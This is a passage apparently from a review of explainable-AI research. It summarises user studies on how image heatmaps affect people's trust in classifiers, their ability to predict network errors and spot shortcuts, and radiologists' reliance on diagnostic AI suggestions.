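Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found a clearer effect from varying what the explanations highlighted. Their 60 students reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label they believed came from an AI. The researchers had actually chosen the labels themselves, so that either 95% or 70% were right, and had drawn the explanations by hand as transparent red boxes. One group saw meaningful boxes over features such as eyes, ears and paws, another saw meaningless boxes over background or nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw no boxes.

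Participants then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the system would get each one right. Finally, they estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage.

Participants who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly fewer right answers on the new photographs than either of the other groups. Their percentage estimates were reliably lower than those of the group without boxes, but not than those of the group with meaningful boxes. These differences appeared even though all participants could see how often the labels were right, because they could tell cats from dogs themselves. Meaningful boxes did not raise either measure compared with no boxes.

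Nourani and colleagues describe the lower figures as underestimates, and they were indeed below the accuracy that participants had observed. But a person who sees a system relying on the grass has good reason to expect errors on new photographs, whatever its record so far. No real network produced the labels, so we can't know whether the lower estimates would have proved right. Nourani and colleagues add that a viewer who rates a system lower because of such a box could be rejecting a faithful explanation.

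The meaningful boxes were as plausible as the researchers could make them but not at all faithful, a combination that Jacovi and Goldberg thought was perhaps the worst. The boxes did no measurable harm in this experiment, but participants could check every label themselves, and each group had only about ten people. People who depend on the explanation because they can't check the answer may behave differently.

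Task difficulty does seem to influence how heatmaps affect trust. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, tried to separate the effect of showing a heatmap from the effect of what it shows. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly several linked factors influence one another. In a more difficult task, simply displaying heatmaps lowered trust, but heatmaps raised trust to the extent that people could interpret them.

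That is nearly the reverse of the presence account. The estimates depend on which influences the researchers built into their statistical model, so they are less direct than a comparison between randomly assigned groups. They agree with the cats and dogs results that people rate a system lower when they can't make sense of its explanation. The two sets of results differ on whether a good explanation adds anything. Perhaps it does only when people can't easily check the answer themselves.

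### Trusting less and following more

Papenmeier and colleagues found the strongest evidence against the idea that explanations raise trust, but also a reason to treat that evidence with caution. Their explanations coloured words in tweets instead of regions in images. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged 15 tweets described as "very similar" with a classifier's answers beside them. The second set was identical to the first, so the researchers could see who had changed their mind and in which direction.

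One classifier was right 97% of the time, another 76%, and a third, trained on reversed labels, only 3%. Each participant saw answers from one classifier, either with no highlights, with the four words that had mattered most to the classifier highlighted, or with four random words highlighted. The highlights of the most important words were faithful, since each classifier gave the same answer at least 97% of the time when given only those four words instead of the full text.

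The table is based on 286 participants. Stated trust is the average score on a 19-item questionnaire. The lower rows show how often people abandoned a correct judgement for the classifier's wrong one, as a share of the times they could have done so.

| | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, 97% classifier | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Stated trust, 76% classifier | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
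| Stated trust, 3% classifier | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Errors followed, 97% classifier | 6% | 36% | 17% |
| Errors followed, 76% classifier | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Errors followed, 3% classifier | 9% | 7% | 7% |

The classifier's accuracy affected stated trust more than explanations did. With the best classifier, people reported the most trust when they saw no highlights. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect an algorithm to reason as they do and are disappointed when highlights show that it doesn't. This expectation is another example of belief projection. With the middling classifier, faithful highlights didn't lower trust, but random ones did.

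People shown faithful highlights said they trusted the best classifier less than people without highlights did, but they followed its errors six times as often. They also accepted its corrections of their own mistakes more often, though that rise was much smaller, from 26% to 32% of opportunities.

The 36% figure is shaky. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each participant had at most about one chance to accept a wrong prediction. With roughly 32 people in a group, 36% is about a dozen people and 6% is two. Papenmeier and colleagues say that this measure was ambiguous and varied widely, and the effect did not appear with the other two classifiers. Coloured words may also persuade in a way that coloured regions can't. A highlighted insult is a reason to call a tweet offensive, and its meaning is clear to the reader, while someone looking at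 a red patch on an image has to guess what the network found there.

Even so, the result suggests that questionnaires about trust can mislead. If Papenmeier and colleagues had only asked people about trust, they would have concluded that highlights make people more cautious.

### Which account fits better

People's stated trust gives little support to the presence account, the idea that merely having an explanation makes an AI seem competent. In the experiments with cats, dogs and tweets, meaningless explanations never raised people's opinion of the system above its level without explanations, and sometimes lowered it. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of studies that compared explanations with random ones or with none. Only about half of those studies found a positive effect on trust, fewer than we would expect if the presence account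 were right.

There is more evidence that a heatmap's content affects trust, but mainly when the highlights are poor. Poor highlights lowered trust in two of the three experiments that compared good highlights, poor highlights and an answer alone. In the third, on ages, the differences were in the same direction. Good highlights rarely raised trust above the level for an answer alone.

In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues scored how well each Grad-CAM heatmap covered the object in the photograph, and found almost no correlation between these scores and people's confidence in the network's answer. If viewers approve of heatmaps that match their own idea of what matters, better coverage should have made them more confident. But a box around a whole bird only roughly matches what a person would mark, and a heatmap that covers the bird evenly might not satisfy someone who expects it to highlight the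 beak.

The presence of highlights may still affect what people do. Participants followed the best classifier's errors more often with random highlights than with none (17% vs. 6%), though in groups of this size the difference is about three or four people. Faithful highlights had an even larger effect, so if the difference is real, both accounts are partly right.

### Higher ratings for cleaner heatmaps

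Two recent studies compared heatmaps only with other heatmaps. They can't show whether having a heatmap matters, but they do show what affects trust ratings.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate heatmaps of small pictures. The heatmaps were all made with the plain gradient method, but they came from three networks. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors. The third had adversarial training and a step that smooths its feature maps. The ordinary network's heatmaps looked noisy, and the other two networks' heatmaps were cleaner.

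Students rated two statements from 1 to 5. One was that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and the other was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." The table shows their average ratings beside the researchers' measurements that didn't involve students. Faithfulness is the score on ROAD, the deletion test mentioned earlier, and higher is better.

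| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Network's accuracy on clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Network's accuracy on animals and vehicles | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness on clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness on animals and vehicles | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

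Trust rose by more than a point while the networks became about 10 percentage points less accurate and the heatmaps became hardly more faithful. The researchers did not reveal which network a heatmap came from, so the students couldn't have known about the accuracy and were judging the heatmaps by how they looked. In their comments, they called the ordinary network's heatmaps too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for clarity. One student praised a smoothed heatmap because it "better matches the object", which describes its plausibility.

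More trust might be deserved in some settings. On images altered to fool them, the ordinary network was right less than 10% of the time, while the other two were right more than half the time. But the task didn't depend on this difference, and the students didn't have to decide whether a particular answer was right. Their ratings measure how convincing the heatmaps were, not whether anyone understood a network better. Because the networks differed along with the heatmaps, the study also can't isolate the effect of a cleaner heatmap for the same network. Each student saw all three kinds of heatmap, which makes the noisy ones look worse than they might have alone.

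Kares and colleagues tested understanding and found that trust ratings were a poor guide to it. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information and communication technology, saw heatmaps of one network, ResNet-50, made by one of three methods: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, or LIME, which hides parts of the image and records how the output changes. For each of 12 classes, participants studied three photographs with heatmaps, estimated the network's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

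The three kinds of heatmap look very different. Grad-CAM gives soft patches of colour, Guided Backpropagation gives outlines, and LIME cuts out whole sections of the image. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the network, their trust in the heatmaps or their satisfaction with them. Participants trusted the outlines from Guided Backpropagation about as much as the other heatmaps, even though in the randomisation tests this method had produced nearly the same outlines for a network with random weights as for a trained one.

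Performance differed between the methods, with accuracy estimates off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. The display may partly explain the gap, because Grad-CAM's heatmap lay over the visible photograph, while Guided Backpropagation had no photograph behind it and LIME had only a faint one. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical measures that Kares and colleagues computed, so the three ways of judging heatmaps each gave a different result.

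Before starting, 96% of the participants agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps, but participants then misjudged 37% to 40% of the further photographs. ResNet-50 classifies about three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If these classes were typical, a participant who ignored the heatmaps and always answered "correct" would have misjudged only about a quarter.

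## Whether heatmaps help people predict a network or find its faults

Kares and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their participants might have misjudged even more photographs without heatmaps. Müller collected studies that measured how well people performed with heatmaps of images, not just how much they liked or trusted the heatmaps. Her search in February 2024 found 68 such studies in 52 publications. In 47 of them, researchers compared how people performed with heatmaps and with no explanation at all.

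| Outcome compared with no explanation | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| Some null result (no detectable difference) | 33 | 70.2% |
| Some cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. A study that found heatmaps made people more accurate on one kind of image, less accurate on another and no faster on either counts in all three rows. At least 12 of the 47 studies must have found both a benefit and a null result.

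The tallies also don't measure effect sizes. A study where heatmaps helped overall but did harm in one condition counts equally as a benefit and a harm, so Müller warns against reading much into the percentages. She set no minimum standard for sample size or statistics, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of performance. Some of the null results may come from studies too small to detect a real effect.

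Müller found a clearer pattern after sorting the studies by task. In AI-focused tasks, people judge or predict the network, for example by saying which label it will choose. In image-focused tasks, people judge the image with the AI's help, as a doctor does when looking for a tumour. Heatmaps helped more often in AI-focused tasks, mostly when the network was wrong. In image-focused tasks, they helped only when the network was right.

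Both findings make sense because the two tasks require different information. Given belief projection, someone predicting a network's answers mainly needs a warning that it is about to go wrong. Someone judging an image needs to find the relevant spot, which a heatmap is more likely to mark when the network's answer is right. Part of the pattern may also arise because people already predict most of a network's correct answers without help, which leaves little room for heatmaps to improve their predictions.

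Most of the studies used older convolutional networks from the ResNet, VGG and Inception families, so the results may not carry over to vision transformers or vision-language models. The trust experiments of 2025 and 2026 don't test this either, because Kares and colleagues also used a ResNet and Bhusal and colleagues didn't ask for predictions.

### Predicting which horses a network will miss

A heatmap comes with an answer the network has already given, so it helps people predict the network only if it teaches them something that also applies to new images. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this on 64 people with a technical background.

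The network was a VGG16 that detected 20 kinds of object. For each of 14 new photographs, participants predicted whether it would report a cat or a horse. They could first study 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half of the participants saw heatmaps for these examples, but nobody saw heatmaps for the new photographs. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output score among the parts of each layer, working back to the pixels.

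Participants correctly predicted whether the network would be right 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The network was right on six of the 14 photographs, but participants expected it to be right about two-thirds of the time. Someone who always predicted an error would have scored 57%, better than the average participant without heatmaps.

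People with heatmaps predicted 44% of the misses and 49% of the false detections. Judging by the averages for all participants, people without heatmaps predicted about 30% of the misses and 45% of the false detections. When the network correctly detected the animal, both groups predicted this about 80% of the time. So nearly all of the improvement was in predicting the network's errors, which fits Müller's pattern. But the study used only four photographs of each kind of error, and Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support firm conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

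The gain on misses is also hard to explain. When the network missed an animal, the heatmap usually marked very little, because it shows evidence for the animal and the network had found hardly any. A heatmap also can't mark something missing from the image, such as a horse's hidden head, which a person could describe in words.

Participants also listed features they thought the network responded to. Among people who saw heatmaps, 84% of the listed features were ones a heatmap can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% among people who didn't. For horses, people who saw heatmaps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and background and colour less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps helped people learn what the network is sensitive to. But the lists show only what people noticed, since nobody tested whether the network's answer would change if a horse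 had no tail.

The shift in attention could also do harm. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may lead people to neglect properties such as darkness or low contrast, which a heatmap can't mark because they belong to the whole image. A network may miss a horse because of either one.

### The snow behind the wolf

The horse detector had many faults, and nobody knew exactly what they were. In an older and better-known experiment, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) planted a single fault. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. They used 20 photographs to train a simple statistical model to tell wolves from huskies, with inputs from an early layer of Google's Inception network. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

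Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the snow, and answered the same questions again.

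| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the experiment had no control group. The students answered twice, and they could tell from the first round of questions that how the classifier worked was worth thinking about. Almost half had already suspected that the snow mattered, and some of the others might have suspected it on a second look without any explanation.

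### Wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues repeated the wolf test with separate groups and added two other tasks. Each task had about 240 online workers, divided into eight groups of about 30. In each of three rounds, they studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. Only the five studied photographs came with heatmaps, because people could guess the answer from a heatmap of a new photograph without learning anything about the network.

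- In the wolf task, a network of the Inception family relied on the background. Half of the answers shown were wrong, so a person who simply recognised the animal would score 50%.
- In the leaf task, a network told apart two plant families whose leaves can't be distinguished by their shape. Participants had to learn which details mattered, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- In the fox task, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confused. Half of its answers were again wrong.

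Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different attribution method. One group saw only the photographs and answers. The last group saw control maps, which marked the parts of a photograph that stand out visually. A program computed these without using the network, so they contained no information about it. The table shows prediction accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

| What participants saw in training | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
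|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the wolves. This result, which had a proper comparison group, confirms the main point of the 2016 test. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, where Grad-CAM, the best method for the wolves, scored lowest.

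Colin and colleagues conclude from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, because people with control maps did slightly worse than people with no explanation on the wolves and foxes but slightly better on the leaves. The control maps are more useful for ruling out the possibility that people learned more in the wolf task simply because any marking on a photograph makes them look harder. If that were true, the control maps should have helped too.

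### Guessing an error that one already knows about

In an experiment on ImageNet photographs, heatmaps made people clearly worse at predicting an algorithm's wrong labels. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers a photograph with its correct label and told them that an algorithm had misidentified it. The workers had to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four were random ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, including one from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad.

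In the first experiment, workers chose correctly 81% of the time without heatmaps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. Shen and Huang then ran a stricter version, showing 200 new photographs to two separate sets of workers. Accuracy was 73% without heatmaps and 63% with them.

They had also sorted the errors by their likely cause. The table shows the results of the second experiment.

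| Likely cause of the error | Photographs | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong label names something that looks similar | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network relied on the scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The network relied on only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The network named another object in the photograph | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

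Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Shen and Huang made educated guesses about the causes by inspecting the photographs, and did not test what the network had used.

In the first row, one of the five labels names something that looks like the object and the other four are random, so people can find the answer without knowing anything about the network. Heatmaps can add little and may distract people, especially when they see five at once. Results from such an easy choice are also weak evidence about harder ones, such as telling a kit fox from a red fox.

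The second row is more surprising, since the wolf tests suggest that heatmaps should help when a network relies on the scene. In one example, the network labeled a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain", though the bathroom had no curtain. Someone looking at the whole room can probably guess this label from the list. Heatmaps that mark separate patches of the room may make it harder to see the scene as a whole. That explanation is speculative, and the row contains only 18 photographs.

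Shen and Huang's workers also knew that every answer was wrong. In the belief-projection experiments, where heatmaps did help people predict errors, participants had to work out for themselves when the network had failed. A heatmap that marks something odd can alert people to an error, but that doesn't help someone who already knows about the error and only has to name the wrong answer.

### Deciding whether a network is fit for sale

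Before using a network, a person needs to know whether it has a serious fault, but may not need to predict its answer for each image. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with a network's labels and heatmaps. They rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

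The networks were versions of ResNet-50 trained to recognise ten breeds. The heatmaps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The table gives median ratings in that order where the paper states them.

| Network | Verdict | Main evidence people used |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4, 4 and 3 | 30% to 40% cited a heatmap that marked what they expected (gradient and SmoothGrad) |
| Trained with a fixed background for each breed | 2, 2 and 3 | The heatmap |
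| Trained on random labels | 1, 2 and 1 | The labels |
| Last layer's weights randomised | Rejected | The labels |
| Sound network shown breeds it had not learned | Rejected | The labels |

People easily caught the three faults that produced visibly wrong labels, and they hardly used the heatmaps to do so. The network trained with fixed backgrounds, such as a road for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees, probably gave mostly correct labels, because the testers saw photographs with the same backgrounds. Most people said that this network's heatmaps did not mark what they expected, but they rejected it less firmly than the others, and some recommended it.

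The ratings depended heavily on the attribution method. With SmoothGrad, the sound network averaged 3.8 and the one that relied on backgrounds averaged 2.0. With Integrated Gradients, the averages were 2.8 and 3.1, so people rated the faulty network slightly higher.

Every participant saw heatmaps, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would have become suspicious without them, just from seeing every pug on the same road. Participants also had a guide to the breeds and could check the labels themselves. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on the labels in a subject they know nothing about.

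### A shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison in a follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people to rate dog-breed networks on the same kind of scale. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of the networks relied on a shortcut, and the researchers warned one randomly chosen group that shortcuts might exist. The table gives median ratings with SmoothGrad heatmaps and with the network's answers alone.

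| | Sound network | Network with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, answers alone | 4 | 4 |
| No warning, heatmaps | 4 | 3 |
| Warning, answers alone | 3 | 4 |
| Warning, heatmaps | 4 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps were ineffective, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. This seems a little harsh, since both groups gave the faulty network a lower median rating than the sound one when they saw heatmaps, but never when they saw only the answers. Still, the difference was statistically significant only among people who had received no warning, and someone who rates a faulty network 3 out of 5 has not caught the fault. The only median as low as 2 came from people who had received a warning and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures the influence of a named concept.

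The researchers also used a computer to check what heatmaps could reveal about three shortcuts: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They scored visual similarity on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. One network had learned to recognise a child's stage of development from a hospital tag on hand X-rays. When the tag was in the picture, the network's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method, against an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. Heatmaps for a network that relied on background blur scored only 0.13 to 0.21.

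Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to X-rays given to a sound network that did not use it, the heatmaps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal. A viewer who sees the tag highlighted in red therefore can't conclude that the network relies on it, as with the captions under the cabs and cucumbers.

A heatmap cannot reveal that a network relies on a shortcut if the cue is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to use a coloured patch in its training photographs of sheep and cows. It misclassified a sheep in a photograph without the patch, and Grad-CAM could not show why because there was no patch to mark. To find the cause, the researchers had to look at the training photographs that had most influenced the answer.

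Someone who doesn't know which cue to look for may have to examine many heatmaps, because a single one can look valid. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes this point, though it re-examines computational methods for finding shortcuts and does not repeat the experiments with people. If 5% of a network's images contain the cue, a person who checks ten random heatmaps has a 60% chance of seeing none that could reveal it, and would need to check 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In the wolf test, by contrast, about half of the ten photographs had snow.

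*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Its evidence comes from an automatic comparison of explanations, which can show that they contain useful information. But a person may not notice that information when looking at one network's heatmaps with no sound network for comparison.

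### When the location gives the fault away

A heatmap shows which part of an image a network relies on, but not what it responds to in that part. This may explain why heatmaps helped with the wolves but not with the foxes. In the wolf task, a viewer who sees that the network relies on the snow can predict that it will probably call a husky in the snow a wolf, without knowing whether it responds to the snow's colour or its texture.

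With the foxes, the evidence for both labels lies on the animal. To test this explanation, Colin and colleagues compared the marked regions of the two classes in each task, using a program that approximates human judgements of visual similarity. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox regions looked very alike. This supports the explanation, but the comparison covers only three tasks, so the foxes could have been difficult for some other reason.

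Poor faithfulness doesn't seem to be the reason. Colin and colleagues also ran deletion tests, and the heatmaps for the foxes did not score consistently worse than those for the wolves and leaves. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least helpful to people in the two tasks where heatmaps did help.

The leaf task shows that heatmaps can help even when two classes look alike. Most people don't know where to look on a leaf, but once a heatmap showed them the right detail, they could apparently see the difference. Learning to tell the two foxes apart would not have helped in the same way, because half of the network's answers were wrong. Even an expert who identified every fox correctly would have predicted only half of the network's answers.

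A viewer also has to know which highlighted areas are unexpected. Most people can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but recognising that a mark on an X-ray is unrelated to the disease may take medical training.

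## Doctors who read heatmaps from diagnostic AI

Radiologists know that a hospital tag on an X-ray has nothing to do with disease, and they can often check an AI's diagnosis against the image. This should help them notice when a heatmap marks the wrong thing. But they also have a firmer idea than other people of where to look in a scan. If viewers judge a heatmap by what they would have marked themselves, one that highlights a real abnormality could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing to a radiologist than to anyone else.

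### What 51 studies of clinicians measured

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Heatmaps and related displays appeared in 37. The table covers only studies that measured an outcome directly, for example with a questionnaire or a test of diagnostic accuracy.

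| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means whether the explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong advice, so it is the outcome closest to overreliance. The two displays that succeeded were designed for that purpose. One gave evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases. In one study where the explanations failed, ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong.

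The 23 improvements in diagnostic decisions are weaker evidence that explanations help than they seem, because some of them come from the AI's advice. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heatmap. The review counts this as a positive result, but the heatmap added less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

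Most of the evidence is also weak. Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias, and 33 included ten or fewer clinicians. (The review's counts for low, moderate and high risk add up to 52, so one must be slightly off.) The neurosurgeons' study is among the eight. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps on real patients' chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and did not change their diagnoses. That result is weak evidence about heatmaps in particular, since the physicians apparently ignored the AI altogether.

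A third low-risk study tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer images. As the researchers added explanation, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location, the clinicians understood the system less and diagnosed less accurately, but their trust stayed the same. In a fourth, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an AI's output better than they did. If that is common, the high scores for understanding in the table partly measure how clear the explanations felt.

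### Experts compare heatmaps with their own findings

In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) asked twelve reporting radiographers to compare heatmaps with their own readings of X-rays, a comparison that the theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto assumes viewers make in their heads. Reporting radiographers have extra training to write diagnoses from X-rays. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders. They first marked any abnormality themselves, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image and said how far it agreed with their marking. At the end of each set, they saw the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal.

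On images where the radiographers saw an abnormality, the heatmap agreed fully with their marking 22% of the time, partly 32% of the time and not at all 46% of the time. The AI's verdicts agreed with theirs much more often, matching the majority's for 26 of the 30 sets in the study.

The radiographers trusted the AI more when its heatmap agreed better with their own marking (rank correlation 0.58). Their trust correlated less strongly with whether they agreed with the AI's verdict (0.37). When a heatmap marked an unexpected place, they could not tell whether the network had really used that place or the heatmap misrepresented what the network used.

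However, the radiographers reported changing their diagnosis because of the AI in only 2 of 216 responses. Trust that rises and falls with each heatmap does little harm if the expert decides alone. But the radiographers were only reporting what they would do, and they had committed to a diagnosis before seeing any AI output.

Ud Din and colleagues describe ten radiologists who read prostate scans and also trusted the AI less because its heatmaps located lesions inaccurately. Even when experts accept the location, they may disagree about what is there, as the radiologists who described the marked areas of lung scans did.

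A heatmap can also lead people to abandon a correct diagnosis. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones judged bone X-rays, first without AI help, then with a heatmap, then with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 sets of X-rays. The table shows how often participants were right when the bone was abnormal.

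| | No AI | Heatmap | Heatmap and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 63% | 51% | 60% |
| Qualified radiographers | 68% | 65% | 85% |
| Average of the two groups | 66% | 58% | 72% |

The fall in accuracy after participants saw the heatmap was statistically significant. Perhaps some had noticed a fracture but began to doubt it when the heatmap showed red somewhere else. Students' accuracy fell more than that of qualified radiographers, and students reported changing their minds more often after seeing a heatmap (24% of the time against 14%). Experience may have protected the radiographers somewhat, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Each participant saw only three sets of X-rays, and 40 of the 94 used a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to finding hairline fractures.

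### How far radiologists follow wrong advice

AI-assisted diagnosis is an image-focused task, and in Müller's review heatmaps helped with such tasks only when the network was right. When the network is wrong, automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, leads to overreliance.

In their 2023 paper *Augmentation or erosion?*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

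| Experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as the others, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tested whether heatmaps help radiologists. In the study, 92 radiologists graded both breasts in 15 mammograms, making 2,760 decisions in total. A simulated AI suggested a grade for each breast, and 8 of its 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one grade and two by two grades. One group could see only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and a third had the heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. Four more groups had all of these aids, and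 three of those groups first watched a video that praised medical AI, warned about it, or did both.

The radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the heatmaps nor the videos made a significant difference to their errors, even though they opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could. In about half of all cases, they looked at the heatmap before the suggestion.

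This is the largest experiment of its kind with radiologists, but it is a poor test of heatmaps that explain a network. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to be diseased. Ud Din and colleagues left the study out of their 51 for that reason. The drawings were also unlikely to expose the errors, because a heatmap that correctly marks where a lump is fits a grade of 3 as well as a grade of 4.

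The statistics may also have hidden an effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues report an average error of only 0.05 grades for radiologists with little experience of AI and 0.06 for those with much experience, although 36% of all decisions were wrong by at least one grade. The averages can be that small only if grades that were too high cancelled out grades that were too low. The AI's errors went equally often in each direction. If the researchers compared the heatmap groups in the same way, a heatmap that made radiologists follow wrong suggestions less often would barely have changed the average. Each of the seven groups also had only about 13 radiologists.

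Differences in difficulty between the mammograms may also explain part of the gap between 78% and 28%. Every radiologist saw the same suggestion for a given mammogram, so the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. But on most of those mammograms, the radiologists' errors followed the direction and size of the AI's errors, which difficulty alone would not explain.

### A biased model and its heatmaps

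Regulators have asked for explanations partly to protect against faulty models. If a model relies on something irrelevant, a faithful heatmap should mark it, and a clinician who notices can disregard the model's answer. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

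The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the models' predictions.

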